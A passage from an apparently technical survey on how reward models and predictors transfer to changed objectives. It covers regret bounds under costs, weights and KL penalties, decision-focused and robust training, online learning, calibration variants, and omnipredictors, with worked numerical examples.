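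| True reward changes by at most δ | 2δ | 2δ, new coefficients |

If the operator subtracts a known cost c(a) from both the true reward and the score of each response, the error on each response stays the same, because (r̂ − c) − (r − c) = r̂ − r. Tang and colleagues use the same cancellation for the KL penalty. The coverage coefficients can still rise, because the new best response may be rarer in the training data. A policy that always returns one response has a coefficient of 1/√p, where p is that response's probability in the data. Suppose the cost changes the best response from one with p = 0.25 to one with p = 0.01, and the best response has the highest score in both cases. Both coefficients rise from 2 to 10, and at s = 0.01 the bound rises from 0.04 to 0.2.

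The cost must be in the same units as the reward. If the operator can estimate each cost only to within κ, the plug-in bound rises by 2κ.

**New weights.** Many developers score several qualities separately and combine the scores in a weighted average. *Preference Orchestrator* (2025) describes systems in which users set the weights, without retraining. The combined score's error is at most the weighted average of the components' largest errors, and regret is at most twice that. Suppose helpfulness scores are accurate to within 0.05 and safety scores to within 0.20. Regret is then at most 0.25 with equal weights and at most 0.34 with a weight of 0.8 on safety. The bound cannot exceed 0.40 for any choice of weights.

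A developer who has tested only the combined score has a weaker guarantee, because errors in the components may cancel. If a response's helpfulness score is 1 too high and its safety score is 1 too low, the combined score is right at equal weights but 0.6 too high at weights of 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety. The table's extra term covers this case.

*MATO* (2026) changes the weights while the language model generates text. It adds up the learned scores for the text so far, raises the weights of neglected preferences and limits how far the weights can move from the user's own. A bound based on the largest component error covers every set of weights the method might reach. However, the learned scores also determine the weights, so an overrated component loses weight it should have kept.

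Removing responses from a list cannot raise e, so the plug-in bound still holds. Adding responses raises that bound if the model's error on one of them exceeds e. If the training data could never contain one of the added responses, the coverage coefficient is infinite and the coverage bound gives no guarantee.

A filter on the reference policy has a milder effect. If the filter keeps a quarter of the probability mass, each remaining response becomes four times as likely. Best-of-16 sampling from the filtered policy then has a density ratio of at most 64, so the upper bound on C rises from 4 to 8.

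Changing β doesn't affect the plug-in bound for the KL-penalised policy, because that bound doesn't contain β. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) criticises earlier proofs of this kind for ignoring the benefit of the penalty. The bound that uses this benefit, e²/(2β), doubles when β is halved.

Coverage is more sensitive to β. For scores between 0 and 1, C is at most cosh(1/(2β)), which is 1.5 at β = 0.5, 3.8 at β = 0.25 and 74 at β = 0.1. With s = 0.01, the corresponding regret bounds are 0.03, 0.08 and 1.5, and the last is too large to be useful.

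The operator also has to retrain the policy. In the example with responses A, B and C, the policy that is best at β = 0.5 has a regret of 0.073 at β = 0.1, even if the scores are perfect.

A penalty can make it easier to collect new comparisons after the objective changes. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* proves that the coverage coefficient of the best penalised policy, relative to another policy's responses, is at most 1 plus a multiple of the other policy's regret divided by β. The multiple depends on exp(2R/β), where R is the limit on rewards. So if the old policy still does well under the new objective, its responses cover the new best policy, and comparing them is useful. Without a penalty, the old policy could have a regret of only 0.001 and still never produce the best response.

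*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives a chi-squared divergence of (n − 1)²/(2n − 1) for best-of-n, which gives the exact coefficient of n/√(2n − 1). Choosing by the true rewards from the same n draws gives the same coefficient, so regret relative to that choice is at most 2n/√(2n − 1) × s, which is 3.0s at n = 4 and 11.4s at n = 64.

The true reward may change because different people judge the responses or because the same people change their minds. If no response's true reward moves by more than δ, the largest error rises from e to at most e + δ, so regret is at most 2e + 2δ. Regret can increase by almost the full 2δ. For example, suppose two responses have scores of 0.50 and 0.49 that exactly match their true rewards, and the true rewards then change to 0.40 and 0.59. Here δ is 0.1, so the bound is 0.2, and choosing the response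 with the higher score gives a regret of 0.19.

The coverage bound also rises by the smaller of 2δ and [C(π̂) + C(π\*)] × d, where d is the root mean squared change in reward on the training data. If the rewards of one response in 10,000 change by 1 and the others stay the same, d is 0.01. With coefficients of 3 and 2, the second term is 0.05, while 2δ is 2, so the bound rises by 0.05.

Large changes may also be harmless. Liu considers raising the cost of a route by 5 in weather where the driver already avoids it, which makes δ equal to 5 but changes no decision.

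Reward models usually predict mean rewards, so a new attitude to risk also counts as a change in the true reward. Suppose response A is worth 1 or 0 with equal probability and response B is always worth 0.4. A reward model that predicts means perfectly scores A at 0.5 and B at 0.4. If the operator now wants the highest chance of a reward of at least 0.3, B is the better choice, because it always reaches 0.3 and A does so only half the time. Liu explains that evaluating a nonlinear objective generally requires the whole distribution of outcomes.

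### Why a low-regret guarantee does not carry over

In the three-response example, a penalty of 0.3 on response A was enough to make model P's choice better than model Q's. With a known penalty of 0.5, the difference is larger.

| | A | B | C | Choice | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | B | 0 |
| Model P | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.0 | B | 0 |
| Model Q | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | A | 0.3 |

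P's regret falls from 0.2 to zero, and Q's rises from zero to 0.3. Q's initial regret of zero required only that A have the highest score, by any margin. Q's scores give A a lead of 1.5 when the true lead is 0.2, so Q selects A until the cost reaches 1.5.

Just below that cost, Q's regret is almost 1.3, which is the range of its errors, since it scores A 1.0 too high and B 0.3 too low. The range of a model's errors limits its regret under any known cost, and some cost always brings regret arbitrarily close to that limit. Such a cost can be built by ruling out all but the most overrated and most underrated responses with large costs, then adjusting the remaining two scores until the overrated response is barely ahead. For P, the range is 0.25, and a bonus of just under 0.05 for A produces a regret of almost 0.25.

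A developer who wants low regret under every possible known cost therefore needs accurate scores, up to a constant for each prompt. Training for decisions can do better only if the developer can rule out some costs.

The reversal happens because the decision loss of Elmachtoub and Grigas does not depend on the scale of the predictions. A model that returns ten times each true reward has zero regret, and so does one that returns a tenth. Once the operator subtracts a cost, the scale determines how much that cost counts. With a cost of 0.5 on A, the first model's predictions give 9.5 for A and 8.0 for B, so the operator wrongly keeps A. With a cost of 0.05, the second model's predictions give 0.05 for A and 0.08 for B, so the operator switches to B, although A is still worth 0.95 against B's 0.80.

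The same thing happens when a driver chooses between two roads. Suppose the first road costs x − 0.85 more than the second, where x is the feature, and a model predicts a difference of 10(x − 0.85). The driver switches roads at x = 0.85 under either formula, so the model has no regret. If the first road is then discounted by 0.2, the driver should switch at x = 1.05, but a driver using the model's predictions switches at x = 0.87.

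### When a decision-focused predictor does transfer

SPO+ does better than this when the conditions for its consistency hold, because a well-specified model trained on unlimited data then predicts the mean costs. The mean of reward minus a known cost is the mean reward minus that cost, so the predictor transfers to the new objective without an extra term in the regret bound.

Noise determines the scale here. If A leads B by 0.2 on average but sometimes trails it, a large predicted lead adds to the loss whenever A trails. Without noise, as in Q's case, the loss does not penalise a large lead. Rewards from automatic checks, such as unit tests, often have little noise, so they may leave the scale undetermined.

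The failure to transfer therefore arises from misspecified models, finite data and methods that minimise regret directly. In a misspecified model, SPO+ leaves errors that don't affect the current decision but may affect a later one. With finite data, many models may have nearly the same loss. Direct regret minimisation does not determine the scale, even with unlimited data and a model class that contains the true model.

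Elmachtoub and Grigas suggest mixing their decision loss with squared error to avoid odd-looking predictions. The mixture would also favour the most accurate of several models that make the same decisions. If the true costs are available for every training example, the developer can instead subtract the new cost from them and retrain.

### Training one model for a range of rewards

*Decision-Focused Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Reward Transfer* (Sharma, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2023) studies what happens when the objective's weights change after training. The learned model predicts how a patient's state will change after a treatment. A program then plans a treatment policy from those predictions and a known reward, which is a weighted sum of aims such as shrinking a tumour and avoiding side effects. The weights may differ between hospitals or patients, while the biology stays the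 same.

Ordinary training maximises the likelihood of the observed changes, while decision-focused training maximises the true return, the total discounted reward that the planned policy earns. The return depends on the model only through the policy, so all models that lead to the same policy do equally well on this objective. When the weights change, however, some of these models lead to much better plans than others.

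Sharma and colleagues use this freedom to choose a model that also works for other weights. Let J_w(θ) be the true return under weights w when the program plans with model θ and those same weights. Their robust objective is to

maximise the average of J_w(θ) over the expected weights w, subject to J_w̄(θ) ≥ J₀,

where w̄ is the set of weights used in training and J₀ is the lowest acceptable return under it. The user has to supply only a range of weights, and the program averages over an evenly spaced grid within it. To adjust the model, it uses implicit differentiation, as in bilevel training.

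The three-response example shows what averaging does. Suppose the cost on A could be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability. A model that predicts a lead of L for A over B, with L in the same range, chooses wrongly when the cost lies between L and 0.2. The average regret is

(L − 0.2)²/2,

which is half the squared error in the predicted lead. Averaged over this range of costs, regret turns into squared error. Q's average regret is 0.32 and P's is 0.02. If the costs only ranged from 0 to 0.1, A would always be the right choice, and any predicted lead above 0.1 would do. Robust training therefore lies between decision-focused learning and ordinary prediction, and a wider range of objectives brings it closer to prediction.

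**The theorem.** Let ε_w be the largest error that the learned model makes over a single step, measured in discounted future value under weights w. If γ is the discount factor, Sharma and colleagues prove that the predicted long-run value of any action is wrong by at most

ε_w / (1 − γ).

For a decision-focused model under weights it was not trained on, their bound is γr_max/(1 − γ)², where r_max is the largest reward in one step. They argue that the robust model has the tighter guarantee because its training lowers ε_w across the range of weights.

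The comparison between the two bounds is weaker than it looks. Values lie between 0 and r_max/(1 − γ), so no error can exceed r_max/(1 − γ). The second bound is larger than this limit whenever γ is above 0.5. At γ = 0.9 it is 90r_max, while the largest possible error is 10r_max. The second bound would hold for any transition model, and the first also holds for a decision-focused model with its own ε_w. The robust objective raises average return, but this does not guarantee a small ε_w for each set of weights. The theorem also concerns errors in predicted values. A standard argument converts a bound on these errors into a bound on the policy's regret, but multiplies it by 2/(1 − γ), or 20 at γ = 0.9.

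A simulation with 20 states and two actions provides better evidence. Training used a weight of 0.2 on the first objective, and the robust model was designed to handle any weight from 0 to 1. For weights above 0.8, the bound computed for the robust model was lower than the decision-focused model's actual error.

In a synthetic task, an agent moves in one of two directions at each step. The true step length is 1.5 in the first direction and 5 in the second, but the model class allows only one number for both. The training reward depends only on the first direction, so decision-focused training learns a value close to 1.5. Maximum likelihood gives 3.25, the average.

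The new objective puts up to 20% of the weight on the second direction, where reward rises with distance up to 13, beyond which there is a large penalty. An agent at 10 that expects a step of 1.5 plans to stop at 11.5, but it lands at 15 and incurs the penalty. The decision-focused model's return dropped sharply as the weights moved away from those used in training. The maximum-likelihood model transferred better, and the robust model did best, with almost no loss of return under the original reward.

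The second task was planning treatment with the drug temozolomide in a brain tumour simulator, using a linear model of the patient. Training gave tumour shrinkage a weight of 0.75 and limiting drug concentration a weight of 0.25, while the tests varied the weight on shrinkage from 0.5 to 1. With only four to six doses, the robust model's plans reduced mean tumour diameter by about 35%, compared with 20% for the decision-focused model. For patients who could tolerate more doses, both models' plans reduced it by about 50%.

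| Root mean squared prediction error | Maximum likelihood | Decision-focused | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug concentration | 0.142 | 3.936 | 1.699 |
| Proliferative tissue | 0.873 | 3.476 | 2.358 |
| Quiescent tissue | 6.804 | 7.527 | 7.412 |
| Damaged quiescent cells | 5.193 | 5.917 | 5.298 |

The robust model's error is between the other two in every row, consistent with the calculation with A and B. The maximum-likelihood model had the lowest errors but produced poor policies, so lower prediction error was not enough by itself. The robust model's errors were useful. For example, it overestimated drug concentration late in treatment, so its plans held back doses when side effects mattered. The decision-focused model had the opposite bias, and its plans gave the drug more aggressively.

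The third task was treating low blood pressure, using records of 5,939 intensive-care stays, 2,000 of them for training. The model was a table of transition probabilities between 24 patient states under four combinations of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. The training reward counted only blood pressure and kidney function. For comatose patients, Sharma and colleagues moved 75% of the weight to oxygen and consciousness. The decision-focused model's estimated return fell substantially as the weights moved away from those in training. Maximum likelihood was steadier but low throughout, and the robust model had the highest return across the range. These returns are estimates from reweighted past records, and no patient received the recommended treatments.

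To apply the robust method to a reward model, a developer would need an expected range of objectives and a trustworthy value for each resulting policy. Sharma and colleagues had a simulator for the first two tasks, but a developer with only preference labels has no equivalent.

### Objectives that keep moving

*Online Decision-Focused Learning* (Capitaine, Haddouche and colleagues, 2025) lets the model adapt to changes as they happen, whereas robust training prepares it for them in advance. In each of T rounds, a decision maker sees features, predicts the costs, picks the option with the lowest predicted cost and then learns the true cost of every option. Both the feature distribution and the rule that generates the costs can change from round to round.

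Regret here compares the model with others in its class rather than with the best possible decisions. Static regret is the total cost minus the expected total cost of the best single model over all T rounds. Dynamic regret uses a harder benchmark that can switch to the best model in every round.

Capitaine and colleagues assume that the parameters, the costs and the model's sensitivity to its parameters are bounded, but they do not assume a well-specified class or a stable environment. They also limit near-ties. For every parameter setting, the probability that the two best options are within ε of each other in predicted cost must be at most a constant times ε^ν, for some ν between 0 and 1. This rules out any setting that gives every option the same predicted cost, such as all-zero coefficients in a linear model.

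The algorithms smooth the decision by adding a regularising term, because the true loss has no useful gradient. They also rely on an oracle, a procedure that finds parameters whose smoothed loss is within ξ of the minimum. In practice this would be stochastic gradient descent, which may not get within ξ of the minimum on a non-convex loss.

The first algorithm minimises all past smoothed losses together, with some random noise added. Apart from logarithmic factors, its average static regret is at most of order

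m^(3/4) n^(3/2) T^(−1/4) + ξ,

where m is the number of parameters and n is now the number of faces of the feasible set. Halving the first term takes 16 times as many rounds. With a billion parameters, T would have to reach about 10²⁷ just to offset the factor m^(3/4).

The second algorithm takes a gradient step after each round. Its average dynamic regret is at most of order

√n × ((1 + P_T)/T)^(1/4) + ξ,

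where P_T is the total distance between the oracle's solutions in successive rounds. If P_T stays bounded, the rate is again T^(−1/4). If it grows as √T, the rate is about T^(−1/8), and if it grows in proportion to T, the bound doesn't shrink at all. That could happen even in a stable environment, because each solution fits the data from only one round.

Both results concern averages, so neither limits the regret in the rounds just after an abrupt change.

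The accompanying experiment reduced the knapsack problem to choosing one item out of K, over 5,000 rounds and ten runs. The decision maker used a linear model, although the costs were a highly nonlinear function of the features. Half of each parameter vector behind the costs was fresh noise in every round. Both algorithms had lower average costs than online versions of squared-error training and SPO+, but their predictions had higher squared errors. The noise varied around a fixed centre, so the experiment tested performance under constant fluctuation more than under lasting change.

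The method does not apply directly to reward models, because the operator of a language model rarely learns the value of every response the model could have returned.

Adapting all the time may also be unnecessary. *Deciding When to Decide* (Zheng, Wiberg and Zhu, 2026) gives a test for whether a change in the data has made an existing decision bad enough to replace. The test uses half of the new data to find a better decision and the other half to estimate how much better it is. Suppose the estimated improvement is 0.05 over 400 cases, the per-case differences have a standard deviation of 0.4, and the operator tolerates a gap of 0.01. The test statistic is √400 × (0.05 − 0.01)/0.4 = 2.0, above the 5% threshold of 1.64, so the operator should replace the existing decision.

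Zheng and colleagues illustrate the idea with police districts that balance demand between two stations. If demand grows equally everywhere, the data change but the old boundary is still best, whereas the boundary may need to move if demand shifts between neighbourhoods. Their method also infers how the planner weighed competing aims, by finding weights that make the old decision optimal on the old data. An operator who has just set a new objective can skip that step.

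### One model per decision-maker

Different users may also have different objectives at the same time. Raeth and Ludwig (2026), in *Decision-Aware Training for Sample-Based Generative Models*, train models that forecast a whole distribution of outcomes, such as tomorrow's possible wind speeds. Their loss is

(1 − v) × energy score + v × decision loss.

The energy score measures the accuracy of the whole forecast, and only the true distribution minimises its expected value. The decision loss measures how badly the action based on the forecast turns out. The true distribution also minimises its expected value, but so does any other forecast that leads to the same action. When Raeth and Ludwig used the decision loss alone, at v = 1, the actions in a synthetic test were still good but the forecast distribution degenerated.

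For any v below 1, the true distribution is again the only minimizer, whatever the user's costs, so a perfectly trained model would suit every user. Real models have limited capacity and are trained on limited data, so v and the costs determine where their errors occur.

In one test, a wind farm had to commit to a level of output six hours ahead, with a penalty for falling short. Turbines shut down when the wind exceeded about 22 metres per second, as it did in roughly 5% of observations. At v = 0.9, the decision loss for a diffusion model fell by 11% around and above that speed, and the energy score improved by 12%. Forecasts became slightly worse at speeds where output is steady, and the average decision loss over all speeds hardly changed. A user with different costs might prefer the original model.

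Raeth and Ludwig acknowledge that their method needs a separate model for each decision-maker, because the costs are part of the training loss. An omnipredictor is instead a single predictor that users can adapt to any loss in a family.

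## Predictors with guarantees for many objectives at once

A predictor can serve objectives that nobody has chosen yet if it forecasts outcomes and leaves each user to work out the best decision. Nobody has perfect forecasts, which would suit every user, so theorists have studied which weaker properties are enough and how much data is needed to learn them. These guarantees suit tasks with an observable outcome, such as whether code passes its tests, better than tasks that rely on human comparisons.

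### Forecast calibration

A forecast is calibrated if events given probability p happen a fraction p of the time. Suppose instead that outcomes forecast at 0.9 happen 70% of the time. One user pays 0.5 to act and earns 1 if the outcome happens, so this user acts whenever the forecast is above 0.5. Acting earns 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 on average. This user would also act on a correct forecast of 0.7, so the error doesn't reduce their earnings. A second user pays 0.8 to act for the same reward, so this user acts whenever the forecast is above 0.8 and loses 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1 on average.

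A developer who trained only on the first user's decisions would have no reason to correct the forecasts. Changing the forecast from 0.9 to 0.7 protects both users, because the first still acts and the second doesn't.

The same argument works for any cost t. When a calibrated forecast is p, acting earns p − t on average, and the user acts only when that is positive. The argument also works for any number of actions, because with a yes-or-no outcome each action's average payoff depends only on how often the outcome happens. No other rule based on the forecast alone can do better.

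But a rule that also uses other information can do better. Suppose the forecast of 0.7 covers equal numbers of short questions, where the outcome happens 90% of the time, and long questions, where it happens 50% of the time. The forecast is calibrated, but the second user never acts and so misses an average gain of 0.1 per short question.

### U-calibration

A low squared error doesn't protect every user either. Suppose a forecast is 0.9 in half of all rounds, when the outcome happens 70% of the time, and 0 in the other half, when it never happens. Its mean squared error is 0.125, compared with 0.228 for a constant forecast of 0.35, the outcome's overall frequency. The second user would still do better with the constant forecast, because acting on the varying one loses an average of 0.05 per round.

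In *U-Calibration*, Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023) judge a sequence of forecasts by the regret of the user it serves worst. A user's regret is how much more they would have earned from a constant forecast equal to the outcome's overall frequency. Every user with bounded payoffs corresponds to a bounded proper scoring rule, meaning one that gives the best expected score for announcing the true probability. The U-calibration error is the largest regret over all such rules.

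Calibrated forecasts always have a low U-calibration error, but some uncalibrated forecasts do too, which makes U-calibration easier to achieve. If an adversary chooses the outcomes, no method can guarantee a total calibration error below order T^0.528 over T rounds. Kleinberg and colleagues give a randomised method with a U-calibration error of order √T. For a million rounds, ignoring constants, the lower bound for calibration is about 1,500 and the guarantee for U-calibration is 1,000. The best calibration algorithm they cite guarantees only T^(2/3), or 10,000.

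U-calibration is also easy to check when outcomes are binary, because the worst regret among users with a single yes-or-no threshold is within a factor of two of the worst regret overall. However, the benchmark is a constant forecast, so a low U-calibration error doesn't show that the forecasts use the question's length or any other feature well.

### Decision calibration

Calibration becomes much harder when there are more than two possible outcomes. A forecast is then a list of probabilities, and full calibration requires the outcome frequencies to match each list the forecaster uses, among the cases that receive it. With ten outcomes and probabilities in steps of 0.1, there are 92,378 possible lists, compared with 11 for a binary outcome.

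Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, require only that users can predict their own losses correctly. Let p(x) be the forecast for input x, y the actual outcome, and ŷ an outcome drawn from the forecast. The forecast is decision calibrated for a family of losses if

E[ℓ(ŷ, d(p(x)))] = E[ℓ(y, d(p(x)))]

for every loss ℓ in the family and every rule d that is the plug-in decision for some loss in the family.

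No user can gain by adopting another user's rule, because a user's own rule has the lowest predicted loss, and for both rules the predicted loss equals the actual loss on average. Users also know in advance how much they will lose on average, which helps when outcomes arrive late or never.

For users with a limited number of actions, decision calibration needs a number of samples that is polynomial in the numbers of actions and outcomes, whereas full calibration needs exponentially many. Zhao and colleagues' method improved decisions based on neural network forecasts for skin lesions and ImageNet photographs. However, *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that decision calibration is computationally inefficient even when every user has only two actions.

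The computation is easier when the list of users is known. *Online Omniprediction with Long-Term Constraints* (Bechavod, Lu and Roth, 2025) uses a related condition, with running time that grows linearly with the number of users. Users can differ in their payoffs, budgets and other constraints. Each user stops taking an action once that action has broken a constraint, so the total violation is at most the number of actions, and regret is of order √T.

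### Omnipredictors

An omnipredictor must compete with rules that use the input x, not only with rules that use the forecast. Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021), in *Omnipredictors*, define it for a loss family L, a benchmark class C of functions from inputs to actions, and a tolerance δ. A predictor p is an (L, C, δ)-omnipredictor if, for every loss ℓ in L, there is a post-processing function k_ℓ such that

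E[ℓ(y, k_ℓ(p(x)))] ≤ min over c in C of E[ℓ(y, c(x))] + δ.

The benchmark can be a different function for each loss, while the predictor stays the same. The natural post-processing step is the plug-in decision, which for a binary outcome is

k_ℓ(p) = the action t that minimises p ℓ(1, t) + (1 − p) ℓ(0, t).

This step needs no data. For squared loss it returns p, for absolute loss it rounds p to 0 or 1, and for the second user it means acting when p is above 0.8.

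The true probabilities give an omnipredictor for every family and every class. Gopalan and colleagues show that the same guarantee is possible without learning the true probabilities or assuming that the model class contains them.

An ordinary classifier may not be enough for two users with different objectives. Suppose an outcome has probability x₁/(x₁ + x₂), and the first user should act when x₁ > x₂ and the second when x₁ > 4x₂. A linear classifier built for the first user might score inputs by x₁ − x₂. It gives the input (1.0, 0.5) a score of 0.5 and (0.5, 0.1) a score of 0.4, although their probabilities are 0.67 and 0.83. The second user should act only on (0.5, 0.1), but any cut-off low enough to include it also includes (1.0, 0.5).

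### How multicalibration gives the guarantee

Multicalibration, which comes from research on fairness, requires forecasts to be calibrated within every group in a large collection, not only overall. The forecast of 0.7 for both short and long questions does not meet this requirement.

Gopalan and colleagues state the condition in terms of covariance. They divide the inputs into cells and forecast the average outcome in each cell. The forecast is α-approximately multicalibrated for C if, for every c in C, the absolute covariance between c(x) and y within each cell averages at most α over the cells. Functions in C then add almost no linear information about the outcome beyond the forecast. For the cell with short and long questions, let c be 1 for short questions and 0 for long ones. The covariance is 0.5 × 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.10. Splitting the cell by length reduces it to zero, and the second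 user can then act on the short questions.

The proof that this gives an omnipredictor takes any benchmark c and any convex loss whose slope with respect to the action is at most B. Within a cell, c may recommend many different actions. Replace them with two: the average of c over cases where the outcome happens, and its average over cases where it doesn't. No real user could do this without knowing the outcome, but convexity ensures that it never raises the expected loss. Because the covariance is small, the two averages are nearly equal, so replacing both with the cell's overall average raises the expected loss by at most 2αB. The benchmark now takes one action for the whole cell, and the plug-in decision is the best single action. Therefore

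δ = 2αB.

With α = 0.01 and B = 1, an omnipredictor loses at most 0.02 more than the best benchmark for each loss.

An algorithm builds such a predictor by repeatedly searching for a function in C that still has a large covariance with the outcome in some cell, then using that function to refine the cells. Each substantial correction lowers the squared error, so the process must end. The search requires a weak learner, a procedure that finds a rule somewhat better than guessing whenever C contains a fairly good one.

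Convexity matters in this proof. Gopalan and colleagues show that multicalibration for C can fail to give an omnipredictor for non-convex losses or for benchmarks that apply a cut-off to functions in C.

### Calibration and multiaccuracy

Gopalan, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability*, derive the guarantee from a different pair of conditions, which can be easier to meet. Their argument replaces every real outcome with a simulated one that happens with probability p(x). The forecasts are the true probabilities of the simulated outcomes, so the plug-in decision does at least as well on them as every benchmark. If the replacement changes the expected loss of the plug-in decision and of each benchmark by at most ε, the guarantee holds for real outcomes with δ = 2ε.

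Write Δℓ(t) = ℓ(1, t) − ℓ(0, t) for the effect of the outcome on the loss from action t. The changes in expected loss are then

- E[Δℓ(k_ℓ(p(x))) × (y − p(x))] for the plug-in decision;
- E[Δℓ(c(x)) × (y − p(x))] for the benchmark c.

Calibration makes the first change zero, because the factor that multiplies the error depends only on the forecast. Multiaccuracy makes the second small by requiring the errors to be nearly uncorrelated with the functions Δℓ(c(x)).

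Multiaccuracy alone is not enough. Suppose the outcome happens 70% of the time in every group, and the forecast is 0.9 for a random half of each group and 0.5 for the rest. The errors average to zero in each group, but the second user acts on the forecasts of 0.9 and loses 0.1 each time.

The number of functions the multiaccuracy condition must cover depends on the loss family. The losses used in linear and logistic regression can be written as g(t) − yt, so Δℓ(t) is −t and the condition only has to cover C. Covering C is also enough for any bounded loss, convex or not, if every benchmark has a yes-or-no output. Gopalan and colleagues' algorithm alternates between correcting errors that correlate with a benchmark and recalibrating the forecasts, and both steps lower the squared error.

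### Samples and rates

Early omnipredictors needed far more data than a model trained for one loss. The 2022 method needs on the order of 1/ε¹⁰ samples, compared with 1/ε² for a single loss, according to *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim, 2025). For ε = 0.1, that is ten billion samples instead of a hundred, ignoring constants.

Okoroafor and colleagues removed most of this difference for binary outcomes by weakening calibration. Full calibration adds up the absolute error at every forecast value. Their version, proper calibration, adds up the errors on each side of one threshold at a time, so that errors on the same side can cancel. If forecasts alternate between too high and too low along the scale from 0 to 1, the calibration error is large, but the errors nearly cancel on each side of any threshold. Proper calibration is enough because, after post-processing,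 any bounded loss behaves like a proper loss, which is essentially a mixture of threshold decisions. For losses with bounded slopes and N benchmarks, their method's regret over T rounds is about √(T log N), which matches the best rate for a single loss up to a logarithmic factor.

Liu, Luo and Ratliff's *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond* (October 2026) examines how large the loss family can be. Mixable losses, which include squared loss and log loss, are curved enough that a forecaster can combine several predictions with little added loss. Liu and colleagues achieve regret of order T^(1/3) for all mixable proper losses at once and prove that no method has a better exponent.

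Liu and colleagues show that an adversary can force a regret of at least T/12 when the guarantee must cover all bounded proper losses at once, even with only two benchmarks. The adversary chooses each input by halving an interval, so that some threshold perfectly separates the outcomes whatever they are, and reveals that threshold only at the end. Okoroafor and colleagues state in their introduction a √T rate for losses of bounded variation, a family that includes all bounded proper losses. The T/12 bound implies that this rate needs a further condition, such as benchmarks that take only finitely many values.

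| Loss family, binary outcomes | Total regret over T rounds | Average regret at T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Finite set of mixable proper losses | Constant | 0.000001 |
| All mixable proper losses | T^(1/3) | 0.0001 |
| All losses with slopes up to a fixed limit | √T | 0.001 |
| All bounded proper losses | At least T/12 | At least 0.083 |

The first three rows leave out constants, logarithms and the number of benchmarks. A developer who trains on a fixed random sample does not face an adversary, so the last row does not apply there.

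Predictors of this kind need more samples when there are more possible outcomes. In *Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass Omniprediction*, Hu, Tian and Yang (February 2026) give a method that needs about ε^−(k+1) samples for k possible outcomes. At ε = 0.1, that is about a million samples for five outcomes and a hundred billion for ten. They explain that the number of samples must grow exponentially with k for any method that goes through calibration and multiaccuracy.

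Outcomes can also be vectors, such as the rewards of several responses. If a user's loss is linear in the vector, only the average outcomes matter, and the number of samples needed for decision calibration grows polynomially with the vector's length d. A risk-averse user has a non-linear loss. Lu, Roth and Shi (2025), in *Sample Efficient Omniprediction and Downstream Swap Regret for Non-Linear Losses*, approximate such losses by linear functions of a longer vector. For a fixed d, the number of samples is polynomial in 1/ε, but in general it grows exponentially with d. Some utility functions from economics are exceptions, such as constant elasticity of substitution, which needs only polynomially many samples in d.

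### When the outcomes are comparisons

A developer could apply these results to preference data by treating a prompt and two responses as the input and the annotator's choice as the binary outcome. A calibrated forecast of 0.7 means annotators prefer the first response 70% of the time. This is useful if the downstream objective is to win comparisons. If the objective is true reward minus a cost, the operator also needs to know how much better the first response is.

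Under the Bradley–Terry model, one response's lead in reward over another is the log-odds that it wins, but converting a calibrated probability into log-odds does not give a calibrated lead. Suppose a predictor assigns the first response a 0.7 probability of winning in every pair in a group, when the true probability is 0.9 in half the pairs and 0.5 in the other half. The log-odds of 0.7 are 0.85, while the true leads are 2.20 and 0, or 1.10 on average. If the operator subtracts 1.0 from the first response's reward, the predicted lead becomes negative, which favors the second response. Choosing the second response in every pair gives an average reward 0.10 lower than choosing the first.

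Automatic checks fit the theory better, because the reward can be whether code passes its tests. However, calibrating the forecast for each response separately does not guarantee a good choice from a list. Suppose every prompt has two responses, and the first always has a forecast of 0.7. On easy prompts the first response passes 90% of the time, and the second has a correct forecast of 0.8. On hard prompts the first passes 50% of the time, and the second has a correct forecast of 0.6. If easy and hard prompts are equally common, all three forecasts are calibrated. But the operator chooses the second response on easy prompts and the first on hard ones, so on every prompt the chosen response is 10 percentage points less likely to pass than the other.

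The version of decision calibration that Lu and colleagues use would detect this problem, because it requires forecasts to be right on average across the cases where the user makes a given choice. Here, the forecast of 0.7 is too high whenever the operator acts on it.

### The benchmark class and the loss family

An omnipredictor's guarantee is relative to the best rule in C, not to the best possible decision. Regret is therefore at most

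δ + the lowest regret of any rule in C.

If C contains only simple rules, such as choosing the shorter response, even the best of them may have a regret of 0.15, so a δ of 0.02 guarantees only a regret of at most 0.17. A class of large neural networks would probably contain better rules, but multicalibrating against it requires repeatedly searching for a network that can still detect a pattern in the predictor's errors.

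The new objective must also belong to the loss family. A known penalty is easy to include if the outcome is a reward, since it doesn't affect the forecast. The basic definition uses the same loss for every input, but a length penalty depends on the response, which is part of the input. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) extends omniprediction to losses that depend on the individual input. A KL penalty also fits in principle if the policy itself counts as the action.

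When the outcome is a vector of graded rewards, the guarantee is hard to extend to a new attitude to risk, because that attitude makes the loss non-linear. If the true reward changes, no loss family helps, because the forecasts still describe the original annotators' judgements.

### When optimisation changes the distribution

All the guarantees for fixed samples assume that users' cases come from the same distribution as the training data, but training a policy on the scores violates this assumption. A limited change in the prompts is manageable. Gopalan and colleagues' 2021 paper shows that multicalibration for a rich enough class also gives an omnipredictor for each group of inputs that the class can identify. For benchmarks with values between −1 and 1, the error α grows by a factor of up to 2 divided by the group's share of the data, so the factor is up to 20 if all the prompts become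 coding questions, which made up 10% of the data. *Panprediction* (2025) aims for a single predictor that works for many downstream tasks as well as many losses, and shows that about ε⁻³ samples are enough for a deterministic predictor.

Perfect calibration would hold even after some kinds of policy optimisation. Suppose that, for each prompt, the reference policy's responses with a score of s have an average true reward of s. Best-of-n sampling and the exact KL-penalised policy change a response's probability by a factor that depends only on the prompt and the score. This reweighting does not change the average true reward at each score, so the new policy's expected true reward equals its expected score.

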